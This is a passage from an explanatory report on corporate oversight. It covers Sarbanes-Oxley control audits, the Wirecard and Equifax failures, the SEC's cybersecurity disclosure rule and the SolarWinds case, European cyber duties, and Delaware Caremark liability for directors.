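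*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed the first decade of research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved after the Act, but that research on whether the Act caused the improvement was weak. It also found the evidence on the Act's net value to society inconclusive, and later studies have produced conflicting results.

### How often the auditor's opinion gives a warning

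An auditor's opinion on internal controls is most useful if it alerts investors before the accounts go wrong. The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a 2023 study of companies that had to restate their accounts. In 34% of cases, the auditor had already found the controls ineffective, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. In the other 66%, the auditor had approved the controls and revised its opinion only after the problem became public.

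Those figures understate the benefit of the audit, since they leave out every company that fixed a weakness before it caused an error, perhaps because the auditor was about to report it. But they also show that investors cannot treat a clean opinion as strong protection. Similarly, in a 2017 study of 127 fraud cases, auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36.

GAO also examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023 and found that management cited ineffective controls in 93. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company correcting its accounts can hardly claim that its controls worked.

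The SEC found only two cases in its recent data in which management and the auditor disagreed about whether the controls were effective. Management may be repeating what the auditor discovered, because each side learns of the weaknesses the other finds before the company files its report. The rarity of disagreement therefore does not prove that the auditor's opinion is redundant.

### Financial experts on the audit committee

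Two studies from around the time of the Act found fewer restatements at companies with a financial expert on the audit committee. *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2004) matched 88 companies that restated their results in the 1990s with similar companies that did not. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) did the same for 159 companies that restated in 2000 or 2001, and also counted experts on the full board. Only the first study found a link between restatements and the committee's independence.

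Selection bias considerably weakens both results. Experts have reputations to protect and may decline to join a company whose accounts look doubtful. A chief executive who wants honest accounts is also more likely to bring in an expert, a good finance chief and a demanding auditor. Matching companies by size and industry removes neither problem. The studies support having an expert, but they cannot show how many errors an expert prevents.

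Companies with and without a financial expert are harder to compare in later data, because nearly every large company now names one. The SEC's definition is also broad enough to include a former chief executive who supervised a finance chief but never prepared accounts.

### Wirecard and the missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, told investors on June 22, 2020, that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The money had supposedly been in trustee accounts at banks in Asia. Wirecard filed for insolvency three days later. EY's German firm had approved the company's accounts for about a decade.

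Several safeguards had failed by then. Internal controls offered little protection because the false records came from inside the company. Wirecard's supervisory board, which under German law oversees the managers, had no audit committee until 2019, and the law did not require one. When the Financial Times published allegations of accounting fraud that year, Germany's financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against the newspaper's journalists and banned investors for two months from increasing their bets against Wirecard's shares.

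The external auditor's failure was the most serious, because checking that cash exists is one of the most basic steps in an audit. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard rather than asking the bank in Singapore directly. Eight decades earlier, Price, Waterhouse had similarly accepted forged letters about McKesson's inventory. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

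In October 2019 the supervisory board hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate the allegations, and the following April KPMG reported that it could not verify the money. Section 404 did not apply to Wirecard, so the case does not test the American rule directly. But Wirecard's regular auditor, relying on the same documents, would probably have given a favorable opinion on its controls too. Germany made audit committees compulsory for companies like Wirecard in 2021.

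### What companies pay, by size

Nobody knows exactly what section 404(b) costs, because a company pays its auditor one fee for examining both the accounts and the controls. GAO therefore measured how fees changed at 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. The median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. It rose by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for a trial run, and by $47,000 the year after. With revenue held constant, companies that needed an auditor's opinion on their controls paid 19% more than exempt ones. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies.

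Companies also pay for their own staff, software and consultants. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, internal costs averaged between $1 million and $1.3 million at companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion, and about $1.8 million at larger ones. A cost of $1 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue, and a cost of $1.8 million is less than 0.02% for one with $10 billion.

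Companies and regulators disagree about whether the cost is rising. One audit committee member told GAO that the auditor's hours spent testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the audit fee from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB, which regulates auditors, but PCAOB officials replied that the standard for these audits had not changed since 2007. Such steep increases were probably not typical, because Protiviti found that internal costs were roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, and GAO found no significant change in audit fees in its sample from 2019 to 2023.

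### The case for exempting small companies, and the reply

*Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* (Mithu Dey and Sullivan, 2012) found that small companies pay proportionately more for the control audit than large ones, even after the PCAOB simplified its standard in 2007. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fee to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Other biotechnology companies say they would rather spend the money on scientists and clinical trials.

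Critics also argue that much of the work is paperwork. Auditors, finance executives and audit committee members told GAO that PCAOB inspectors now raise more minor points and demand more documentation. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Ann Wagner, chair of the capital markets subcommittee, said that raising capital "shouldn't be driven by how to avoid a duplicative audit", as quoted in PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Impact on Capital Markets*.

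Supporters reply that investors demand higher returns when they cannot trust a company's accounts. The SEC cites *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity* (Ashbaugh-Skaife et al., 2009), which examined companies that had reported flawed controls and later received a clean opinion. Investors' required annual return fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the time the clean opinion was disclosed. On $100 million of shares, that is $1.5 million a year, several times the usual audit cost. The drop reflects both the repaired controls and the auditor's confirmation, so the opinion alone is worth less than this.

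Fewer than 6% of exempt companies bought the opinion voluntarily in 2024, though more would be expected to if the benefit were that large for everyone. Some managers may be avoiding an audit that would embarrass them, and none has much reason to consider the benefit to investors in other companies. But the low rate also suggests that for most very small companies the opinion costs more than it returns.

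Supporters of exemption add that lighter rules would persuade more companies to go public. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies.

### The SEC's 2026 proposal

The June 2025 hearing also considered a draft bill to make the SEC revise its size thresholds, according to the House Subcommittee on Capital Markets' *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025). In May 2026, the SEC itself proposed requiring the auditor's opinion only for companies that have a public float of at least $2 billion and have been filing reports for five years. Management would still have to assess the controls at every company.

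The change would exempt 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that now need the opinion. The companies left in the top group would account for 93.5% of the market's total public float. The SEC argues that the newly exempt companies are more established than those already exempt, that analysts and large investors watch them more closely, and that their controls have recently been audited. It estimates that the whole package, which also cuts other disclosures, would save companies about $1.9 billion a year. The SEC took comments until July 20.

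Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC that it should not adopt the proposal in its current form. The energy equipment maker GE Vernova, which already obtains the opinion, would become exempt under the five-year condition because it separated from General Electric too recently, despite having a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. Georgiev also objects to measuring coverage by share of the market, because the existing rules protect investors company by company.

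The example exposes a flaw that the SEC could fix by shortening the waiting period for large companies. The $2 billion threshold is harder to judge because most of the research covers companies a small fraction of that size. The SEC acknowledges that past findings may not predict what would happen to the companies it now wants to exempt.

Other proposals would relax requirements related to the audit. The SEC has proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. The New York Stock Exchange wants to give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit function, Cohn (2026) reported in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*. The internal auditors' association opposes the exchange's proposal.

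### A smaller and gentler auditors' regulator

The PCAOB survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). The SEC then removed four of the PCAOB's five board members and made Demetrios Logothetis its chair, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, down 9.4%. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) reports that the chair's pay was cut by 52%.

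Logothetis wants inspectors to use the audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky. The change could allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Audit firms know their clients far better than an inspector does, so their assessments are valuable. But a firm that has misjudged a client, as EY misjudged Wirecard, may rate it as safe, so inspectors will still need to pick some audits themselves.

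In June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed to soften its new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. The standard would require firms with more than 100 public clients to have at least one independent person evaluate the firm's judgment of its own quality system. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Proposes Rollbacks to Quality Control Standard Amid Audit Firm Pushback* reports that the proposal would drop this requirement, to which auditors and the US Chamber of Commerce had strongly objected. As of July, the rest of the standard was still due to take effect on December 15, 2026, according to the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms (CAQ 2026).

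In August the PCAOB announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

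## How boards took on cybersecurity, 2011 to 2026

Federal law requires public companies to have a board committee for the audit, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but not one for cybersecurity. Most large companies still assigned cybersecurity to a committee as breaches became more common and the SEC pressed companies to tell investors about them. Public companies disclosed 28 breaches in 2011 and 188 in 2021, according to figures the SEC (2023) cited when it adopted its cybersecurity disclosure rule.

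### The guidance of 2011 and 2018

In 2011 the SEC's staff told companies that several existing disclosure rules might require them to report cyberattacks and cybersecurity risks, although none of the rules mentioned cybersecurity. If hackers have already stolen a retailer's customer records, for instance, an annual report that describes such a theft only as a possibility could mislead investors. The guidance created no new duty, and each company decided for itself whether an attack was important enough to mention.

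The SEC's commissioners issued their own cybersecurity guidance in 2018. It covered the existing rule that companies describe how their directors oversee risk. It also advised companies to consider restricting insiders' share trading between the discovery of a breach and its announcement.

Disclosure improved but remained inconsistent. Some companies reported attacks in their Form 10-K, and others used a press release or their website. The SEC's staff also found news reports of attacks that companies had never mentioned in their filings. In 2021 companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach, and the median company then took another 56 days to disclose it.

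### What Equifax's directors knew in 2017

Equifax keeps credit records on most American adults, which lenders use to decide whom to lend to. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free program for building websites, published a fix for a serious flaw. Equifax's policy was to install such fixes within 48 hours. Equifax did not install this one on a website where consumers could dispute errors in their records, and its scans failed to find the unprotected system. Attackers got in that May and stayed for 76 days, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018).

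The table shows how the news moved up through the company. The dates come from press timelines in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution and CIO Dive and from the testimony of Richard Smith, the chief executive at the time.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since detection |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 | Security staff notice suspicious traffic | 0 |
| July 31 | The chief information officer tells Smith about it | 2 |
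| August 15 | Smith learns that hackers have probably stolen consumer data | 17 |
| August 17 | Senior managers discuss the theft of "large volumes" of data | 19 |
| August 22 | Smith tells Mark Feidler, the board's lead director | 24 |
| August 24–25 | The other directors hear in conference calls | 26–27 |
| September 7 | Equifax tells the public | 40 |

Smith had an interest in showing that the facts had reached him slowly. Outside investigators had concluded by August 11 that the hackers might have taken personal data, but Smith says no one told him until August 15. Even by his own account, he didn't tell the lead director until a week after he learned of the probable theft. Equifax was widely criticized for taking 40 days to disclose the breach publicly, but the median company took longer in 2021.

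The directors had a better opportunity to act before the attack. If a committee had asked whether Equifax had a policy on installing security fixes, it would have been told, truthfully, that the policy was strict. But the Senate subcommittee that had investigated Enron reported in 2019 that Equifax's own auditors checked this work in 2015, found more than 8,500 known flaws with overdue fixes, and never did a follow-up audit. A director who had asked for the number of overdue fixes every quarter could have seen whether the backlog was shrinking. That number would not have included the system the attackers entered through, because the scans did not find it. The board therefore also needed someone to test the scans.

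Equifax's chief information officer and chief security officer retired on September 15, and Smith, the chief executive, retired on September 26. Feidler became chairman. The board appointed a special committee to investigate share sales that four executives had made in the days after Equifax discovered the breach. The committee concluded that none of the four had known of the breach. Its report appears in the record of the House Financial Services Committee's *Examining the Equifax Data Breach* (2017).

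Regulators then gave Equifax's board specific duties that few other boards had. Under a 2018 agreement with eight states, the directors had to approve a written assessment of the company's security risks and improve their oversight of its internal audit. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, requires the board or one of its committees to certify every year that Equifax is complying with the settlement. An outside assessor must examine the security program every two years. These terms resemble parts of the audit system, but they apply only to Equifax.

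### The four-day report

The SEC voted three to two on July 26, 2023, to adopt a cybersecurity disclosure rule for all public companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023). Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said that losing "a factory in a fire" or millions of files may matter to investors, as quoted by Cooley PubCo (2023). He wanted companies to report cyber incidents more consistently.

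A company must now file a public report within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. The test for materiality is the same one that applies to errors in the accounts. The report describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. If the company does not yet know some of this, it files what it has and amends the report later. Larger companies had to comply from December 18, 2023, and smaller ones from June 15, 2024.

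The reporting period starts when the company judges the incident material, not when it discovers the incident, but the rule requires the company to make that judgment without unreasonable delay. In practice, the rule also sets a deadline for telling the board. Suppose it had applied in 2017, and Equifax had judged its breach material on Thursday, August 17, when senior managers discussed the large volumes of stolen data. The public report would have been due on Wednesday, August 23, a day before most of the directors heard about the breach.

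The definition of an incident is broad enough to include an accidental leak, or a series of small related intrusions that matter only in combination. It also covers incidents on systems that belong to someone else, such as a cloud provider, because a company could otherwise escape the rule by hiring contractors to run all its computers.

Opponents feared that early reports would alert attackers who were still inside the network, or show other hackers where to strike. In response, the SEC dropped several proposed details from the reports, including whether the company had repaired the damage. A company may also delay its report if the US Attorney General finds that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The SEC did not consider reports to other agencies sufficient, because those are designed for regulators, customers or people whose data was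 stolen, not for investors.

### The annual description of board oversight

The other half of the rule, Item 106, took effect with annual reports for financial years ending on or after December 15, 2023. Each company must describe how its board oversees cybersecurity risk, name any committee responsible, and explain how the directors learn about the risk. It must also describe management's role, including the relevant expertise of the people in charge.

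The SEC's original proposal would also have required companies to disclose how often the board discussed cybersecurity and whether directors considered it when they set strategy. Some companies objected that these requirements would push every board toward the same arrangements, and the SEC removed them.

Item 106 only requires a company to describe its cybersecurity processes, "if any", so a company whose board pays no attention to the subject can comply by saying so. As with the financial expert rule under section 407 of Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC relied on companies' reluctance to make an embarrassing admission. But a company without a financial expert has to admit it, while almost any board can truthfully write that a committee receives regular updates on cybersecurity.

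### Why the SEC dropped the disclosure of directors' expertise

The SEC had also proposed that companies disclose and describe any cybersecurity expertise among their directors. To reassure candidates, the proposal stated that a director named as an expert would carry no greater legal liability than the others. Supporters said investors needed the information to judge a company's defenses and to vote on directors.

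Critics replied that directors oversee many technical risks without being specialists in them. They also predicted that the disclosure would act as a quota, pressing companies to appoint an expert because few would want to admit to having none. They argued that there were too few qualified people for every board to have one, and that small companies would struggle most to find one. Some thought the money would be better spent on the security department. The National Association of Corporate Directors told the SEC that an expert "cannot make up for poor oversight processes", according to IR Impact's *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element* (2023).

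The SEC was persuaded that managers do most cybersecurity work, and that directors with broad experience of risk often oversee them well. That reasoning would apply almost as well to accounting, where the rules do require expertise on the committee. The rules may differ because an audit committee reviews the accounts themselves and has to understand disputes between management and the auditor, while a committee overseeing cybersecurity mostly reviews reports about other people's work. But directors who cannot tell a good security report from a bad one depend heavily on the person presenting it.

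### Whether expertise or committees reduce breaches

The research offers little support for either side. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and Young, 2016) found that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one. Recently formed committees accounted for the difference, which faded as committees grew older. Share prices fell less after outside attacks at companies with a committee, which suggests that investors valued the committees.

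Technology committees are unlikely to cause breaches. A board that feels its company is at risk has more reason to create a committee, and a new committee may press managers to look harder for intruders and disclose what they find. The link between committees and breaches fades over time, perhaps because committees gradually improve security, or because boards form them during unusually dangerous years that then pass.

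The evidence about executives is somewhat more encouraging. Kwon, Ulmer and Wang (2013), in *The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches*, found fewer breaches at companies whose top management team included a technology executive. But companies that promote such a person may also spend more on security, so the executive's presence may explain only part of the difference.

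All such studies, like the research on audit committees and restatements, can count only the failures that come to light. The SEC cited evidence that companies underreport cyber incidents. If an expert director makes a company better at detecting breaches and more honest about them, its record will look worse. The four-day rule may eventually give researchers more complete data, but nobody has yet shown that a cyber expert on the board prevents breaches.

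### What the largest companies disclose

The accounting firm EY has tracked the cybersecurity disclosures of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, since 2018. The figures up to 2024 come from EY's *Cybersecurity disclosures*, and the 2024 figures cover the 79 companies that had filed by the end of May that year. Niemann, who leads EY's forum for audit committees, reported the 2025 figures. A dash means that the 2025 report does not include that measure.

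| Companies that disclose | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees cybersecurity | 76% | 85% | 89% | 95% | – |
| Oversight by the audit committee | 61% | 67% | 72% | 81% | 78% |
| Cyber expertise on the board, or a wish for it | 42% | 61% | 68% | 85% | 86% |
| Reports to the board by the chief information security officer | 9% | 16% | 28% | 70% | – |
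| Alignment with an outside security framework | 2% | 4% | 20% | 57% | 73% |
| Simulated attacks or tests of the company's response | 3% | 6% | 9% | 47% | 58% |
| Education and training on cybersecurity | 15% | 28% | 47% | 82% | – |

In 2019, the first year of Niemann's comparison, 4% of companies disclosed an outside framework and 3% disclosed simulations.

Boards had accepted responsibility for cybersecurity well before the SEC asked about it, since three-quarters of these companies already named a committee to oversee it in 2018. Most chose the audit committee, which usually takes on new kinds of risk, although it already had a heavy workload.

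The steepest increases came between 2022 and 2024, when the SEC's rule took effect. The share of giant companies that reported rehearsing for a cyberattack rose from 9% to 47% in those two years, but many were probably doing so already and had never had a reason to mention it. The series is therefore better evidence of the rule's effect on filings than of changes in how boards handled security.

Some of the disclosures counted in these percentages are also vague. In 2024, 95% of companies mentioned how often management reported to the board or a committee, but only 57% committed to reporting at least once a year or once a quarter. The rest used words such as "regularly". The row on education counts any training that a company uses to reduce cyber risk, including courses that teach employees to spot fraudulent emails, so it does not measure how many companies train their directors.

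### The campaign to repeal the rule

In January 2026 the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K, the disclosure rules that include Item 106. The review is meant to end requirements that companies disclose immaterial information, according to *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026).

In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five banking and securities trade groups asked the SEC to repeal the requirements for both the annual description and the four-day report. They argue that the rule singles out one risk and takes up the time of people who could be strengthening defenses. They also say that describing officers and their duties may help criminals impersonate them. If the SEC keeps Item 106, the groups want it to narrow the definition of an incident.

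Their most persuasive point is that companies now describe their cybersecurity in much the same way. SIFMA suggests many have copied their peers or shaped their procedures around the rule's headings. EY's figures are consistent with this, since they show nearly every company making some of the same statements, which cannot help an investor choose between them.

The case against the four-day report is weaker. The groups say that the general duty to disclose material information is enough, but companies already had that duty in 2021, when they typically took eight weeks from discovery to disclose. The four days are not strictly comparable with those eight weeks, because they run from when the company judges the incident material, but a fixed deadline still gives managers less room to wait for a better moment.

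Gunderson Dettmer's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* predicted that the review would produce proposals later in 2026. The SEC's pay proposal that November, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would not amend Item 106.

### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software that organizations use to manage their computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that attackers had inserted a vulnerability into its main product, Orion, which left up to 18,000 customers open to intrusion. SolarWinds had learned of the attack two days earlier. Its share price fell by more than 16% on the day of the disclosure. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the attack.

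In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about weak security. The SEC had never before charged a security chief individually over cybersecurity. Shareholders had separately sued SolarWinds's directors, and those of the hotel company Marriott after a breach there, but failed in both cases.

On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, by Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024), describes the ruling. Their law firm had filed a brief on behalf of business groups supporting SolarWinds.

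The part of the ruling with the widest consequences concerned the internal accounting controls that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires. The SEC argued that SolarWinds's source code and network were among its most valuable assets, so the required controls must include protections against hackers. Engelmayer answered that this reading would let the SEC regulate "the selection of padlocks for storage sheds". He ruled that the law covers financial accounting and could not reasonably extend to a company's "password and VPN protocols", as quoted in Mondaq's *Partial Motion to Dismiss Granted in SolarWinds*.

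The SEC also alleged that SolarWinds's system for passing information upward was defective because staff had not reported two earlier incidents to senior managers. Engelmayer found that two misclassified incidents do not prove a faulty system, especially when nobody could have recognized their importance at the time. The ruling is fair to the company, but it means a board can miss the first signs of a disaster without anyone having broken the disclosure rules.

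The one claim that survived concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website that the company limited employees' access to its network and enforced a strong password policy. According to the SEC, the company had given many employees access to the entire network, one server's password was "solarwinds123", and Brown knew the statement was false. Companies could therefore still be held liable for specific false claims about their security, even on a page written for customers.

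In July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On November 20 the SEC instead dropped the case for good. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency used its discretion and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. SolarWinds called it "a welcome vindication", according to The Record's *SEC voluntarily dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit*. The dismissal means no higher court will review Engelmayer's reading of the 1977 law. Other judges can disagree with his ruling, but it would make it harder for a future SEC to treat poor security as a failure of accounting controls.

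### Direct duties in New York and the European Union

Some regulators tell boards what to do about cybersecurity as well as what to disclose. In 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services introduced a cybersecurity rule for the firms it licenses, and in 2023 it amended the rule to strengthen the board's duties. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. The EU's NIS2 directive covers other important sectors. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, but many missed that deadline.

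| | New York's rule | DORA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Banks, insurers and other firms with a license from the department | Most financial firms in the EU | Mainly medium and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport and health |
| The board's duty | Oversee the security program, review regular reports and confirm that management has given it enough resources | Approve and oversee the management of technology risk, set its budget and bear final responsibility | Approve the security measures and oversee how managers carry them out |
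| Directors' knowledge | Enough to oversee the program, with advisers if necessary | Up-to-date knowledge, with regular training | Training |
| Independent checks | Independent audits at the largest firms | Regular internal audit, and realistic attack tests at least every three years at selected firms | Audits that regulators can order |
| First report of a serious incident to the authorities | Within 72 hours | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of discovering it | Within 24 hours of discovering it |

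Under Item 106, an American manufacturer can leave cybersecurity entirely to its technology department as long as it describes the arrangement accurately. Under NIS2, a German power company's directors must approve the security measures themselves and can be liable if the company breaks the rules. For the most important organizations, national authorities can also seek to have a chief executive temporarily suspended from management.

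New York's cybersecurity rules require a firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer to personally sign a yearly statement that the firm complied, or to admit where it did not. This resembles the certifications required by section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley.

The European duty of training also partly settles the argument over expertise that the SEC left to companies. It requires every director to learn something about cybersecurity, rather than the board to recruit one specialist. This avoids the shortage of experts and makes it harder for directors to leave everything to one colleague. But a short course will not enable a retired banker to judge a network's defenses, and a board can still approve a security plan it barely understands. The European duties are too new for there to be good evidence on whether they reduce breaches.

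### How AI-found software flaws changed the board's task

When the SEC adopted its rule in 2023, it noted that researchers had used AI to write code for cyberattacks, and that even people who could not program might do the same. In 2025 Niemann found that the threat from generative AI that companies mostly described was deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice. By 2026 AI models were also finding serious flaws in widely used software much faster than human researchers had.

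This helps defenders, because software makers can fix flaws they know about. But a fix protects customers only after they install it, and publishing it also shows attackers where the flaw was. At Equifax, the 76-day intrusion began about two months after the fix was published. Attackers with AI can study a fix and write an attack within days or hours, so a company as slow to install fixes as Equifax was may no longer have two months before it is attacked.

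The volume of security fixes is another difficulty. Suppose a company can test and install 100 fixes a week, and its suppliers begin to send 150. After a 13-week quarter, it has 650 fixes waiting. A committee that hears only how many fixes the staff installed will see a steady 100 a week and miss the backlog. It needs to know how many serious fixes are overdue, how long they have waited, and which ones affect systems that outsiders can reach. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, so a long backlog can be tolerable if staff fix the most dangerous flaws first.

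Directors also have to decide in advance who may take a profitable website offline at short notice and how much disruption the company will accept, because a committee that meets quarterly cannot make those decisions in an emergency. Installing a fix before it is fully tested can break a system that customers rely on, but waiting for the tests can let an attacker in. Once the committee has made these decisions, it can ask for a rehearsal. It can also ask whether the security budget still matches the work.

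### The five questions applied to cybersecurity

At most of the largest companies, a named committee is clearly responsible for overseeing cybersecurity. The companies chose this arrangement, however, and outside regulated industries no rule stops a board from moving cybersecurity to another committee or leaving it to the full board.

Whether a board counts as competent in cybersecurity depends largely on what the company says about itself. The 86% of companies that disclosed cyber expertise in 2025 include some that said only that they were looking for it. Directors can also claim such expertise after attending briefings or earning a certificate. No stock exchange sets a minimum standard for cyber expertise like the one for reading financial statements.

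Directors now get better information about cybersecurity, judging by the 70% of companies whose chief information security officer reported to the board in 2024. But cybersecurity has no equivalent of the quarterly accounts. Each company chooses its own measures, and the manager responsible for the work being measured usually presents them. Unlike the external auditor, the security chief is an employee, and no general rule gives security chiefs the right to speak to the committee without other executives present.

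Cybersecurity falls furthest short of audit in independent checking. No federal rule requires public companies in general to obtain an auditor's opinion on their cybersecurity. Under section 404(b), the external auditor tests who can get into the systems that produce the accounts, but that work may not cover a database of customers' medical records at all. The accounting profession has offered a voluntary examination of cybersecurity programs since 2017. The outside framework that companies named most often in 2024 came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that does not certify compliance with it. Of the Fortune 100 companies in EY's 2024 study, 87% disclosed that they used an independent adviser, but only 10% reported that the board itself engaged with one. If management hires the adviser and summarizes the findings, the adviser is in much the same position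 as the auditors whom Coster appointed at McKesson.

A public company must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days, the same deadline as when it finds its published accounts unreliable. It does not have to publish the cause or say which control failed. A 2022 law will also require critical industries to report attacks to a federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, but those reports will stay confidential. SIFMA described the requirement as still forthcoming in April 2026. A federal review board investigated major attacks and published what went wrong until the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

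## When courts hold directors liable for poor oversight, 1996 to 2026

Shareholders who think directors neglected a serious risk can sue them over the losses that followed. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts have decided most of the law on such suits. Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a 1996 case. Few get past the early stages, and apparently none against the directors of a public company went to trial until 2025.

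### Why carelessness is not enough

Employees of Caremark International, a health care company, were accused of illegally paying for patient referrals, and its shareholders argued that the directors should have known. Delaware's Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in 1963, holding that directors with no cause for suspicion did not need a "corporate system of espionage". In 1996 Chancellor William Allen read that ruling narrowly. Allen wrote that directors could assume employees were honest, but still had to make sure the company had a reporting system that gave them timely information about whether it was obeying the law. Allen also called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on, as quoted in *Duty of Oversight* (2026), from TheCorporateCounsel.net.

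The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), which set out two ways for a claim to succeed. Either the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. The usual evidence of conscious failure is a red flag, a warning that the directors saw and chose to ignore. Either way, the shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

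Judges call this bad faith, and it is worse than negligence. Committee members are negligent if they carelessly overlook a bad result in a quarterly hygiene report, but they act in bad faith if they notice the result, understand that they have to act on it and do nothing.

The difference matters because Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. Disloyalty had usually meant putting one's own interests first, for example by steering a contract to a relative. Holland reasoned that a director who knowingly neglects the job is also disloyal, even without gaining anything. The charter therefore cannot protect directors from damages when a Caremark claim succeeds.

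The shareholders lost in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, an Alabama bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Two men had used accounts at one of its branches to run a Ponzi scheme. Federal regulators concluded that the board had not adequately overseen the bank's program against money laundering. But AmSouth had a compliance officer who briefed the board every year, a compliance department of 19 people, and an audit committee that oversaw the program quarterly. The shareholders conceded that the directors had seen no red flags. Although the controls failed, the directors had made an effort to oversee the program, which was all the law required.

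Procedural rules make these cases even harder to win. The shareholder sues on behalf of the company, which receives any money recovered. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholder must first ask it to sue or show that asking would be futile because at least half the directors could not judge the request impartially. In a Caremark case, showing futility usually means persuading a judge, before any witness testifies, that those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Most of the well-known rulings decide only this preliminary question.

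### Blue Bell and the missing committee

In early 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Jack Marchand, a shareholder, sued the directors and two executives.

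The lower court dismissed the case because the board had received reports on the company's operations from managers and outsiders. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal in June 2019. Blue Bell had some food safety programs and nominally complied with federal rules, but these efforts operated below board level. According to the court's summary, quoted in Jackson Walker's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Directors’ Fiduciary Duties Require Monitoring Mission-Critical Risks*, the shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no process for the full board to address food safety, and no arrangement for being told about food safety reports.

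The court described food safety as "mission critical" for Blue Bell, according to *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). The company made little besides ice cream, and contamination could kill its customers and shut its plants. Directors cannot watch every risk equally closely, and "mission critical" has since become shorthand for the risks they may not leave entirely to managers.

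The ruling also depended on director independence, as the title of Atkins and Lockwood's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) indicates. One director, a former finance chief, owed his career to the family that ran Blue Bell, and the family had helped to get a college building named after him. Although he had spent years outside the company's management, the court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive, a member of that family.

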